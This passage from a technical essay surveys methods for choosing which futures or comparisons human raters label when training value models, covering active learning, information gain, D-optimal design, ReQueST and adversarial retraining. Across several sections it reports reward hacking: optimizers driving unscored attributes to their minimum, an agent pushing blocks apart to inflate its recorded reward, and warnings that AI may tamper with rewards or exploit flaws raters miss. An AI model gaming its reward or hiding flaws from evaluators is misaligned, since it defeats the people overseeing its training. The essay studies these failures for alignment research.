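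A program may be able to do better. *Scenario search* reports that an optimization method produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios than three older methods did. The test used a simple simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated, and a country is far more complex.

### Conflicts among 3,307 values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from values instead of events. They used a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty, that earlier researchers had observed in the answers of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a chatbot to trade one value against the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve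 a company's IT costs.

Each pair also led to two more versions of the request, one leaning toward each value, for about 450,000 attempts in all. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios. They identified 300,000 that were different enough that chatbots behaved differently on even the most similar ones.

The set is large, but it covers few of the possible conflicts between values. Its 150,000 pairs are less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million that the 3,307 values can form. The values can also form about 6 billion groups of three, which the method isn't designed to cover.

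Zhang and colleagues also used the other two descriptions. They found that different generators tended to produce different topics, so they used three. They picked a varied subset with a version of the farthest-point method that favored requests on which chatbots disagreed.

Twelve language models answered the requests, and an automated process that also used a language model graded each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. No human rater judged these scenarios, and people might be divided over different ones.

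Language models weren't consistent judges either. When three of them checked answers against OpenAI's published rules, any two agreed only about 70% of the time. The scenarios are also single requests to a chatbot, which are much simpler than futures of whole societies. Still, a project could use the same method to write futures in which a society gives up one value for another, and then ask people to judge them.

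### Attributes nobody listed

An attribute that is missing from the grid may still vary by chance in the descriptions that raters see, and the value model may learn something about it. If the descriptions also omit it, raters can't respond to it, however many labels they give.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, mathematically modeled an optimizer whose score counts only some of the attributes people care about. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited. They proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise its score by cutting that attribute a little more and spending the freed resources on one that counts.

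Their example is a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score. With some illustrative starting values, and 0 as the lowest possible level, this happens:

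| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, then does more harm than good. The final loss is small here because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for any optimization method and any choice of omitted attributes.

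The theorem also assumes that the score never changes, that the optimizer maximizes it, and that all attributes compete for the same resources. The last assumption is questionable for societies. If public trust makes a country richer, an optimizer that maximizes wealth may preserve trust even if no rater mentioned it. The danger is greatest for things that take resources to maintain but don't raise the score, such as the welfare of people who can't work.

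One remedy is to prevent the optimizer from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard for attributes nobody has listed. Another remedy is to revise the score as the world changes. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are the right things to increase, because a small increase in either uses little of the shared budget. By the midpoint, all four attributes are equally worth increasing, so stopping the optimizer or changing the score then would avoid the loss.

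Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular revisions of this kind keep improving true value up to such a point, provided the optimizer wastes no resources and doesn't move too far between revisions. But the person in their model can see every attribute and knows what each is worth, and is limited only because the score can't include them all at once. Real raters may not know that an attribute matters until they see a future without it.

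## Choosing the futures the model is least sure about

A project can choose the queries whose answers the value model is least able to predict. With covering arrays and distances, the project chooses queries by how futures differ from one another, regardless of what the model has learned. A single value model doesn't indicate how far off its score might be, so researchers usually train an ensemble, which is a group of value models fitted to the same or similar labels. The members start from different random settings or train on different samples of the labels. Their scores tend to differ more where the labels don't determine the score.

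### Three queries and four models

Suppose four value models fit all the labels so far equally well, and the project can make one more query, chosen from three candidates. The first is a pair of cities that differ only in whether they spend their money on parks or museums. The second pairs a society that has heavy surveillance and little crime with one that has no surveillance and more crime. The third pairs a prosperous society with one in a famine.

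A model's score gap for a pair of futures is the first future's score minus the second's. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a predicted share of raters who prefer the first future.

| | Parks or museums | Surveillance or none | Prosperity or famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gaps from the four models | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Predicted share preferring the first | 52%, 52%, 48%, 48% | 88%, 88%, 12%, 12% | 95%, 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% |
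| Standard deviation of the gaps | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.02 bits |
| D-optimal factor | 1.003 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

The simplest acquisition score is ensemble disagreement, the spread of the models' scores. It ranks the famine query first by a small margin when applied to the gaps. This is a poor choice because all four models predict that at least 95% of raters would prefer prosperity. They disagree only about how much better it is, and one more vote for prosperity would do little to resolve that disagreement. Comparing the famine with something nearly as bad would be more informative. If the program measures the spread of the predicted shares instead, the surveillance query ranks first by a wide margin.

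Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit when the model predicts an even split among raters and 0 when it predicts that everyone will agree. The parks and surveillance queries tie by this measure because the average prediction for both is 50%. On parks, all four models predict that raters will split almost evenly, whereas on surveillance each model makes a fairly confident prediction, and two of the four must be wrong.

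### Information gain

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave a formula that separates these two cases:

information gain = H(average of the models' predictions) − average of H(each model's prediction)

For surveillance, the first term is 1 bit, and each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits. The difference, 0.47 bits, is how much one label should reveal, on average, about which models are right. If a rater prefers the surveillance society, the probability that the two pro-surveillance models are right rises from 50% to 88%.

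On the parks query, an answer moves that probability only from 50% to about 52%, because all four models predict nearly the same split. A project would need more than 260 labels on parks to learn as much as it would from one label on surveillance.

Information gain was originally defined as the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's weights. Computing it directly requires refitting the model for every possible answer to every candidate query. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the formula above gives the same result from the current predictions alone. They also criticized an older method that uses only the formula's first term, which in toy demonstrations kept choosing cases where the answers were just noisy.

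The distinction matters for the futures of societies because people often disagree about them, as the raters in Barnett and colleagues' policy study did. Choosing futures by entropy alone could use many of the available labels on questions that raters don't agree on. Such questions score low on information gain, but only once the ensemble has learned from enough labels to predict how raters will split. Information gain also treats the split as noise, although a project may want to know whether raters disagree because two groups hold opposing values.

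### D-optimal design

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It applies to value models that compute a score as a weighted sum of features. For each query, let d be the list of differences between the two futures' features, and let p be the predicted share of raters who prefer the first. The method chooses the set of queries that maximizes:

det( Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ )

Summing over the queries in the set gives a matrix that measures how much their labels would reveal about each weight and each combination of weights. The determinant, det, reduces this matrix to one number, which is larger when the labels would leave a smaller range of weights plausible. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a rater is equally likely to choose either future and close to 0 when the choice is nearly certain. Futures therefore score higher when they differ a lot but are still hard to choose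 between.

When earlier labels count as well, adding one query multiplies the determinant by:

1 + p(1 − p) × variance of the score gap

The last row of the table estimates that variance from the spread among the four models. The famine query has the largest variance, 5, but its p(1 − p) is only about 0.0025. The parks query has the highest possible p(1 − p) but a variance of only 0.01. Only the surveillance query has high values for both, and labeling it would double the determinant.

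### How many labels these scores have saved

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose which clips to show people when training simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, and a program picked the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. People answered 700 queries for each robot task. The researchers reported that choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks.

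Later tests in simulation also gave uneven results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing queries by disagreement helped a robot arm learn some tasks, notably opening a drawer, but made no difference on others. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports faster learning in a walking task. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave only a modest gain over random choice, and the amount of behavior shown in each query mattered more.

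Four recent studies give more detailed evidence, but none of them collected new human answers to the queries that an acquisition score selected. The labels came from a program or from answers that people had already given. This may make the scores look more useful than they would be with live raters, because they tend to select hard questions. Christiano and colleagues let raters say they couldn't compare two clips, and discarded those queries.

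In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight acquisition scores on chatbot answers, using an existing value model in place of human raters. They used two collections of prompts and three language models, and ran each test five times. They applied D-optimal design to the neural network's last layer because that layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, though the network as a whole is not.

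This score did best, both at ranking 500 new answers to each test prompt and at picking the best of the 500. Its results also varied less from run to run than those of the other scores, which included entropy and a version of information gain for batches. All the methods improved when the stand-in for human raters could compare answers to different prompts. For futures, the equivalent might be comparing outcomes for different countries.

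The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Thirty language models wrote answers, an ensemble estimated the quality of each answer, and another language model, Qwen 3 235B, labeled the chosen pairs. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs, using as little as one-sixth of the labels.

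That figure is for a chatbot trained directly on the labels, with no separate value model. Value models needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of the full set, which is a saving of about a third. Nor did the benefit come from uncertainty alone. This table shows the gain over the starting model on each benchmark:

| How the program chose pairs | Chatbot | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
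| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference between methods as significant only if it is at least 0.008 for chatbots or 0.02 for value models. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than random for the chatbot and no better for the value model. Choosing pairs with a large plausible difference succeeded, which seems to conflict with D-optimal design, since that method favors pairs with similar scores. But a pair can have a large plausible difference either because one answer is clearly better or because the ensemble is very uncertain, so the two methods may choose some of the same pairs.

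Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, offer a reason why uncertainty alone can waste labels. They argue that what needs settling is which future is better, and a wide margin of error doesn't matter if the whole of it lies on one side of zero. Their acquisition score is:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

With a margin of two standard deviations, the surveillance query scores 4 and the parks query scores 0.2. The famine query scores 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, so more labels on it are unnecessary.

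In one of their examples, the true gap is 1 in all but one of d separate comparisons, and a small number ε in the remaining one. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps collecting labels for all d comparisons and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule drops the easy comparisons early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

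Using a more elaborate method based on the same idea, Zhao and Jun proved the first guarantee in this field that depends on how hard the particular queries are. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The number of labels depends mainly on the largest value, over all pairs in the pool, of:

variance of the estimated gap / (true gap)²

When score gaps are bounded, no method can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor. But the guarantee assumes the value model can represent the true values exactly, and it covers only pairs already in the pool. It also requires the most labels for near ties, where an optimizer loses the least value by picking the wrong future.

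They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic data in which people had compared chatbot answers. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out choices better than five other methods, including random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early on but gained little from later labels.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, September 2026) studies assistive robots, using 30 simulated users. Random selection needed 958 queries to predict a user's choices with 10% error, information gain needed 563, and the paper's own score needed 413. At two minutes per query, using the paper's score instead of random selection would save about 18 hours of testing.

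The score ranks a query by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about other options near the user's point of indifference. Many of the queries were again needed because of near ties. On comparisons with a moderate or large difference in value, about 50 queries were enough to reach the same 10% error. Information gain did worse as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice.

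Using a language model in place of human raters adds another risk. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that the model's biases can cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over the chosen ones. Suppose the model favors surveillance too much in stories about rich countries and too little in stories about poor ones. These errors may balance in a random sample, but not if the acquisition score selects mostly stories about rich countries.

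Du and colleagues tested a method that accounts for these biases when choosing queries. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, it cut the average loss by 29% compared with a matching method that ignored the biases.

### Futures that stay uncertain

Choosing by uncertainty makes sense only if labels reduce that uncertainty. Suppose raters' verdicts on a group of futures depend on whether people can emigrate, but the value model's features don't include emigration. Two futures with identical features can then receive opposite labels. The models can't learn the pattern and may keep disagreeing, in which case the program keeps sending raters more futures from that group.

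*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) described this problem in programs that answer questions about pictures. Active learning kept selecting groups of questions that the programs failed to learn, such as those requiring outside knowledge, and did no better than random selection.

Park and Collins suspect a related cause for information gain's poor results with many outcomes. Where labels are sparse, the models' predictions can differ simply because the models extrapolate differently. Information gain offers little protection against outliers because it assumes one of the models is right. If none is, a label may not bring their predictions any closer together.

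Disagreement can also reflect something trivial. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the prompts and answers with the most disagreement may just be longer.

A team can check whether disagreement falls as labels arrive, and stop asking raters about any group of futures where it doesn't. This saves queries, but an optimizer can still choose those futures.

### Ten versions of the same question

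Projects usually send queries to raters in batches. If a program scores each candidate separately, ten slightly reworded versions of the surveillance query may all get the highest scores. Adding one version to the batch doubles the determinant in the D-optimal formula. Adding all ten multiplies it by only 11, whereas ten equally uncertain queries on unrelated topics would multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

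Zhao and Jun showed a similar effect with invented data. They created 100 comparisons, of which 60 were easy and 40 were close calls. Apart from the small difference in value, the close calls all varied along the same single direction. A program that always chose the closest call used most of its labels on those 40. It learned little about the other directions and settled far fewer comparisons than the other methods.

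Scoring the batch as a whole avoids this. D-optimal design does so automatically, and BatchBALD extends information gain to do the same. Smaller batches also help, because the answer to one version lowers the scores of the others before the next batch goes out. Shen and colleagues found that, among batches of 125 to 1,000 queries, D-optimal design worked better with the smaller ones. Retraining their value model took a few minutes, much less time than people would need to label a batch.

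### When every model makes the same mistake

The most serious failure may not show up in any of these scores: the members of an ensemble can all be wrong in the same direction, because they train on much the same labels and usually have the same structure. Ensemble disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. In the earlier example of 1,000 options, the error on the uncovered options had a standard deviation of 5. If 96% of the variance of that error were common to all members, the standard deviation among them would be only 1.

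The five societies that raters scored in the previous section are an extreme case. Every additive model that fits those scores predicts a score of 1 for the surveillance society with no checks on power, although raters would give it −9. The models all agree, so ensemble disagreement and information gain are both zero for that society. Collecting more ratings of the same five societies would only make the models more certain.

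More additive models wouldn't help either, but a model that allows for combinations of attributes could fit the same five scores and still give this society −9. Adding it to the ensemble would create a 10-point disagreement and move the society to the top of the list of queries. So it helps if the members differ in structure as well as in their random starting points. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* had 20 members, but all used the same fixed embedding. If the words "nobody is allowed to leave" barely change that embedding, they are unlikely to change any member's score much.

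Shared error is most dangerous for unfamiliar futures. Low uncertainty normally suggests that the models were trained on enough labels for similar futures, but it can also mean that they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. In that case, the program never sends the future to raters, and an optimizer may be the first to find it. Methods that search for disagreement also miss these errors. They include ReQueST's uncertainty score and Adv-RM, which *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes as looking for high-scoring answers on which two value models disagree.

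One precaution is to choose some queries at random, or for their distance from labeled futures, regardless of the ensemble's uncertainty. This need not make the value model much worse, since random choice did fairly well at training such models in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. They suggest that varied data matters more for this training than large differences in quality. But if a dangerous kind of future is rare, a random sample will probably miss it too.

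Better queries can only partly make up for a value model that is too simple to represent the true values. Park and Collins tried a linear value model on users whose preferences were not linear. Its error leveled off above 10% even with their best method of choosing queries, while a more flexible model kept improving. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only a little. They advise including any outcome that has a reasonable chance of mattering, but not every possible measurement, because the same number of labels would then have to cover more outcomes.

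## Generating futures to ask about instead of picking from a list

The methods in the previous section choose queries from a pool of existing futures. ReQueST instead searches a generator's possible outputs for the future whose label should help the value model most. Reddy and colleagues tested it on digits, navigation and car racing.

### How ReQueST builds a query

ReQueST needs a generator before it needs a rater. For the racing game, the researchers recorded a simulated car driving at random. They then trained a neural network to predict each moment of the game from the previous moment and the driver's action. Combined with a model of starting situations, this gives a probability for any course of events τ:

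p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × ...

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action, and s₁ is the state that follows. For a society, the states might be yearly descriptions of a country, and the actions might be its government's policies.

The value model is an ensemble of four networks. It estimates how likely each step is to be good, neutral or unsafe, and each category is worth a fixed number of points. In the navigation task the values were 1, 0 and −10, so a step with a 20% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being neutral scores −2.

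Ideally, the program would choose the query whose label most improves the behavior of the final system. That is too hard to calculate, so ReQueST uses four simpler acquisition scores:

| Acquisition score | What the program looks for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A future on which the ensemble disagrees | To get labels that are likely to change the model |
| High value | A future the model scores highly | To catch overrated futures |
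| Low value | A future the model scores poorly | To collect examples of harm, which ordinary behavior rarely provides |
| Novelty | A future far from those already labeled | To spread labels widely while the ensemble's uncertainty is still unreliable |

For each acquisition score J, the program looks for the course of events that maximizes:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The program starts from a rough candidate and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the total. This produces four queries, one for each acquisition score. The rater labels every step in them, and the program retrains the ensemble on all the labels so far. This cycle repeats until the rater is satisfied with the model. The queries help the rater decide because they show what the model currently scores highest and lowest, before any robot or car uses the model.

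### What λ controls

The number λ (lambda) sets how much a query's improbability counts against it. Suppose a generator can produce the three social futures below. The numbers are invented.

| Future | J | Probability | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country raises its sales tax | 2 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1.5 | −2.6 |
| A country replaces elections with lotteries | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 3.6 | −8.8 |
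| A jumble of contradictory sentences | 6 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 6 | −0.9 | −63 |

With λ at 0, the program sends raters the jumble. With λ at 1, it sends the sales tax, which would probably have turned up in a random sample anyway. With λ at 0.1, it sends the lottery, which is unusual but still makes sense.

Setting λ is harder in practice because probability is only a rough guide to whether raters can understand a future. A clear story about a very strange society can be as improbable as a garbled story about an ordinary one, and the formula penalizes both equally.

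### Digits, a map and a racing game

Reddy and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, using a program in place of a human rater. In two of the three tasks, they made the test very different from the training setting.

The digits task used only the digits 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in the test. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. For comparison, the researchers trained other value models on the agent's actual behavior in training, when it acted either at random or to get high scores.

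That agent rarely went near the trap in training, so those models never learned to recognize it. In the test, their agents ran into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's value model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent stayed out of the trap. The agent was less reliable at reaching the goal, which it did in roughly 60% to 80% of trials (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*).

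The high-value queries also exposed an error in the model before the test. Early labels marked the lower left of the map as neutral and the goal, farther up and to the right, as good. The model predicted that places even farther in that direction would also be good, so ReQueST's first high-value queries were in the far corner. The simulated rater labeled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal.

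In car racing, the training and test settings were the same. The car earned points for reaching new stretches of road and lost them for driving on the grass. With ReQueST it scored up to about 1,700, compared with less than 1,000 when the value model learned from the car's own driving. Reddy and colleagues attribute the lower score to that driving being too repetitive and rarely leaving the road.

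The search itself contributed to these results. ReQueST's queries led to faster learning on digits and navigation, and to much better driving, than random samples from the same generator did.

However, the generators could already produce the cases that were missing from training. The researchers trained the digit generator on all ten digits and wrote the map's rules of movement by hand. A generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9 might never have produced a recognizable 0. Likewise, a search for social futures can find only those its generator can produce.

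### Where the method helped and where it did not

ReQueST lost its advantage on digits and navigation when Reddy and colleagues tested the value models in the training setting, where it did about as well as ordinary queries or worse. Labels on ordinary behavior train a model well for judging more of it. The method can still help when training and test settings match if ordinary behavior includes too few examples of something that matters, as in car racing. An optimizer can also create a shift between training and test.

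The researchers also removed one acquisition score at a time and tried different values of λ:

| Task | Effect of removing acquisition scores | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Removing uncertainty hurt; removing novelty hurt early but helped later | Intermediate |
| Navigation | Removing uncertainty hurt; removing any other score did not | 0 |
| Car racing | Removing low value hurt most | The strictest setting |

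The navigation result for λ is unsurprising, because the researchers tried only the two extremes and designed the task so that 0 would work better. On digits, they used only uncertainty and novelty. The novelty queries became repetitive because images that were far apart by the network's measure looked like the same few digits. In car racing, low-value queries mattered because they showed the car leaving the road.

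No single recipe worked best everywhere. These comparisons relied on a known true score, which we don't have for the futures of societies, so the right settings would be harder to find there.

### Human contractors in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. In a simulated arena, an agent had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

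Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours while trying to avoid danger, and the researchers trained the generator on those 160 hours of play. Labeling took only ten hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well things were going from moment to moment. In the first round, one contractor spent eight hours labeling 500 clips of random behavior. In the second, one spent two hours labeling 200 clips that ReQueST had generated, half for high predicted value and half for low. The researchers didn't use the uncertainty and novelty scores.

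In the arena without walls, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all of its falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that learned by trial and error from the true score ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to.

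In another version, the agent's recorded reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The trial-and-error agent pushed the blocks apart, which raised this reward without collecting any apples. Only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task. However, they touched the blocks more often than agents in the other version fell off the edge.

The agent did much worse when contractors marked moments as good, neutral or unsafe instead of drawing curves, and barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an agent eating an apple, so the value model had very few examples of success. The curves gave credit for being close to an apple, but the researchers still had to add a bonus for eating one, because otherwise the best strategy would have been to stand next to an apple forever.

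The generator took 16 times as many hours of human work as the labels, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 labeled clips. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to generate futures of societies. The contractors played through the arena 15,000 times, but people can't do that with a country, so the generator would have to come from historical records, simulations or a language model.

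Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognize an unsafe state when they see one. They warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people can't recognize.

### Queries that people cannot answer

The simulated rater in the digits experiment labeled each image by finding the most similar known digits, so it gave an answer even for a meaningless blur. In car racing, ReQueST's objective at first produced incomprehensible queries, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by starting every query from a real scene and restricting how the search could change what happened next.

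Baum and Lang's 1992 attempt to have people label computer-generated characters failed for a similar reason. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the program typically asked about a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. An efficient search leads to such blurs because it keeps asking about the middle of the range where the boundary could be, but people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) names this failure as one of the main reasons that hardly anyone uses algorithms that generate their own queries.

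Angluin and colleagues proposed letting people answer "I don't know." Under their more lenient definition, a handwriting program is correct whatever it does with an image that a person can't identify, such as a blur that could be a 5 or a 7. The same reasoning is dangerous for a value model, because an optimizer may choose one of the futures that raters couldn't judge.

The problem doesn't arise when labels come from experiments. Settles describes a robot that designed and ran its own tests on yeast. Each label recorded whether a mutant strain grew in a particular chemical mixture, so a strange mixture was no harder to label than an ordinary one. The robot spent about a hundredth as much on materials as it would have by choosing experiments at random. Futures can't be labeled this way, because no laboratory test can measure how good they are.

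One compromise is to start from a real example and change only a few details. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, illustrate this with medical records. A record that a program invents from scratch might be gibberish to a doctor, but the doctor can probably make sense of a real one with a few entries changed.

This would help with the earlier example of five societies. If the program takes one of the surveillance societies and removes one more check on power, the raters' score drops from 5 to −9, which reveals a danger that the original five labels missed.

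However, small changes to the listed futures can produce only a small fraction of the possible ones. In the grid of ten attributes with four levels each, each future has 30 neighbors that differ in one attribute. A list of 24 futures therefore has at most 720 such neighbors, out of more than a million possible futures.

Awasthi and colleagues also showed, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that allowing one more change always makes the method more powerful. But *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) showed that for several common kinds of rule, local queries don't help unless one assumes something about which examples are common. This holds even if the program can change n^0.99 of an example's n features, or about 933 out of 1,000. These theorems are about the computation needed to learn yes-or-no rules, so they are only suggestive for futures.

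### Making questions easier

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 meters per second. Under a popular selection rule, which favors questions meant to eliminate half of the possible answers, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, a difference nobody can perceive. The researchers proved that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule, although the answer would be worthless.

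Information gain avoids the problem, since it favors questions that raters should be able to answer confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with people, 15 in simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by information gain and half by the older rule. People found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

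A program can also take the rater's effort into account by choosing the query with the largest value of:

information gain − cost of the query

Suppose we score a query by subtracting 0.03 bits from its value for each minute of a rater's time. A one-minute query worth 0.30 bits then scores 0.27, while a ten-minute query worth 0.47 bits scores 0.17.

In one simulation, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost function that favored pairs differing mainly in one feature, since those may be easier to interpret. Comparing societies this way could encourage the mistake Kagan criticized of assuming that an attribute matters equally in every setting.

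A question may seem odd to people even if they can answer it. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) note that people often find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading.

### Close calls and hidden flaws

To predict which questions raters will find hard, information gain usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula treats an even split among raters as a sign that two futures are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may also split evenly because one future has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Leaving out habits such as favoring the first option, Xing's model is:

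log-odds of preferring A = β × (true value of A − true value of B)

Here β measures how closely raters attend to the relevant difference. If A is better by 4 points and β is 1, meaning full attention, 98% of raters prefer A. If β is 0.05, only 55% do, the same share as if β were 1 and A were better by 0.2 points.

With full attention, one label is enough to identify the better future with less than a 5% chance of error. With β at 0.05, Xing's lower bound implies that the same accuracy requires at least 82 labels, even if the size of the gap is already known.

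This is a serious problem for methods that favor easy questions. When raters split evenly over a hidden flaw, the ensemble learns to expect an even split, and the information gain calculation treats the disagreement as noise. The program then moves on to other questions, even though this future may need closer inspection. For Armstrong's siren worlds, β would be close to zero.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best of three futures and C is the worst. Raters make 100 comparisons of each pair, and they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the others:

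| Comparison | True gap | Votes for the better future |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 60 of 100 |
| A or C | 2 | 60 of 100 |
| B or C | 1 | 88 of 100 |

The majority is right every time. But A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons, while B wins 128 (40 against A and 88 against C), so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B first.

Evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that no single set of scores could fully explain them. The misfit was small, though, and it could have come from combining votes by different people on different prompts.

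Response times may help separate close calls from hidden flaws. In another dataset that Xing examined, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained some. Judging societies is much harder than judging bars, and a quick answer might only mean that the rater missed the flaw.

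### How strange a query should be

A value model often learns the most from the least familiar futures, but these are also the hardest for people to judge. The table below combines information gain with Xing's formula to show how these effects can trade off. Half the models in an ensemble score each new future higher than a familiar one by the number of points shown, and the other half score it lower by the same amount. The disagreement and attention figures are invented.

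| New future | Points above or below | Attention (β) | Information with full attention | Information with actual attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small change in tax policy | 1 | 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| A different system of government | 2 | 0.8 | 0.47 bits | 0.35 bits |
| A society without money | 4 | 0.3 | 0.87 bits | 0.22 bits |
| A society of digital minds | 8 | 0.05 | 1.00 bits | 0.03 bits |

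If raters could judge everything equally well, the program should ask about digital minds. Given how much attention raters actually give, it learns most from asking about a different system of government. That may be a sensible use of one label, but the models will still differ as much as before on digital minds.

A project can try to make strange futures easier to judge, for example by giving raters more time or clearer explanations. Doubling β for the society of digital minds would raise the information from one label almost fourfold, from 0.03 bits to 0.11. Xing argues that better query selection can't replace this help, because it doesn't change how much attention raters pay to a given query. Reddy and colleagues think people may also be unable to evaluate the results of long-term tasks, such as running a public transit system or planning a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest combining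 ReQueST with methods such as recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate complex behavior.

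## Searching for futures the model wrongly scores high

An optimizer will look for the futures that a value model scores highest, so a project can run that search first, which is called adversarial search, and have raters judge the futures it finds. The project then retrains the model on the raters' labels and searches again. This repeated training is called adversarial retraining.

ReQueST's high-value queries are a simple version of this search. But a high-scoring future may really be good, in which case the label may correct nothing. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured this problem with chatbot answers in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They optimized a chatbot against a value model for three times as long as gave the best results, which should have exposed the model's mistakes, and used a larger value model to stand in for true value. Only about 8% of attempts produced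 an answer that the smaller model wrongly scored above an alternative. Often the chatbot wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Their method, Adv-RM, succeeded 99% of the time because it also uses a second value model.

### A high score from one model and a low score from another

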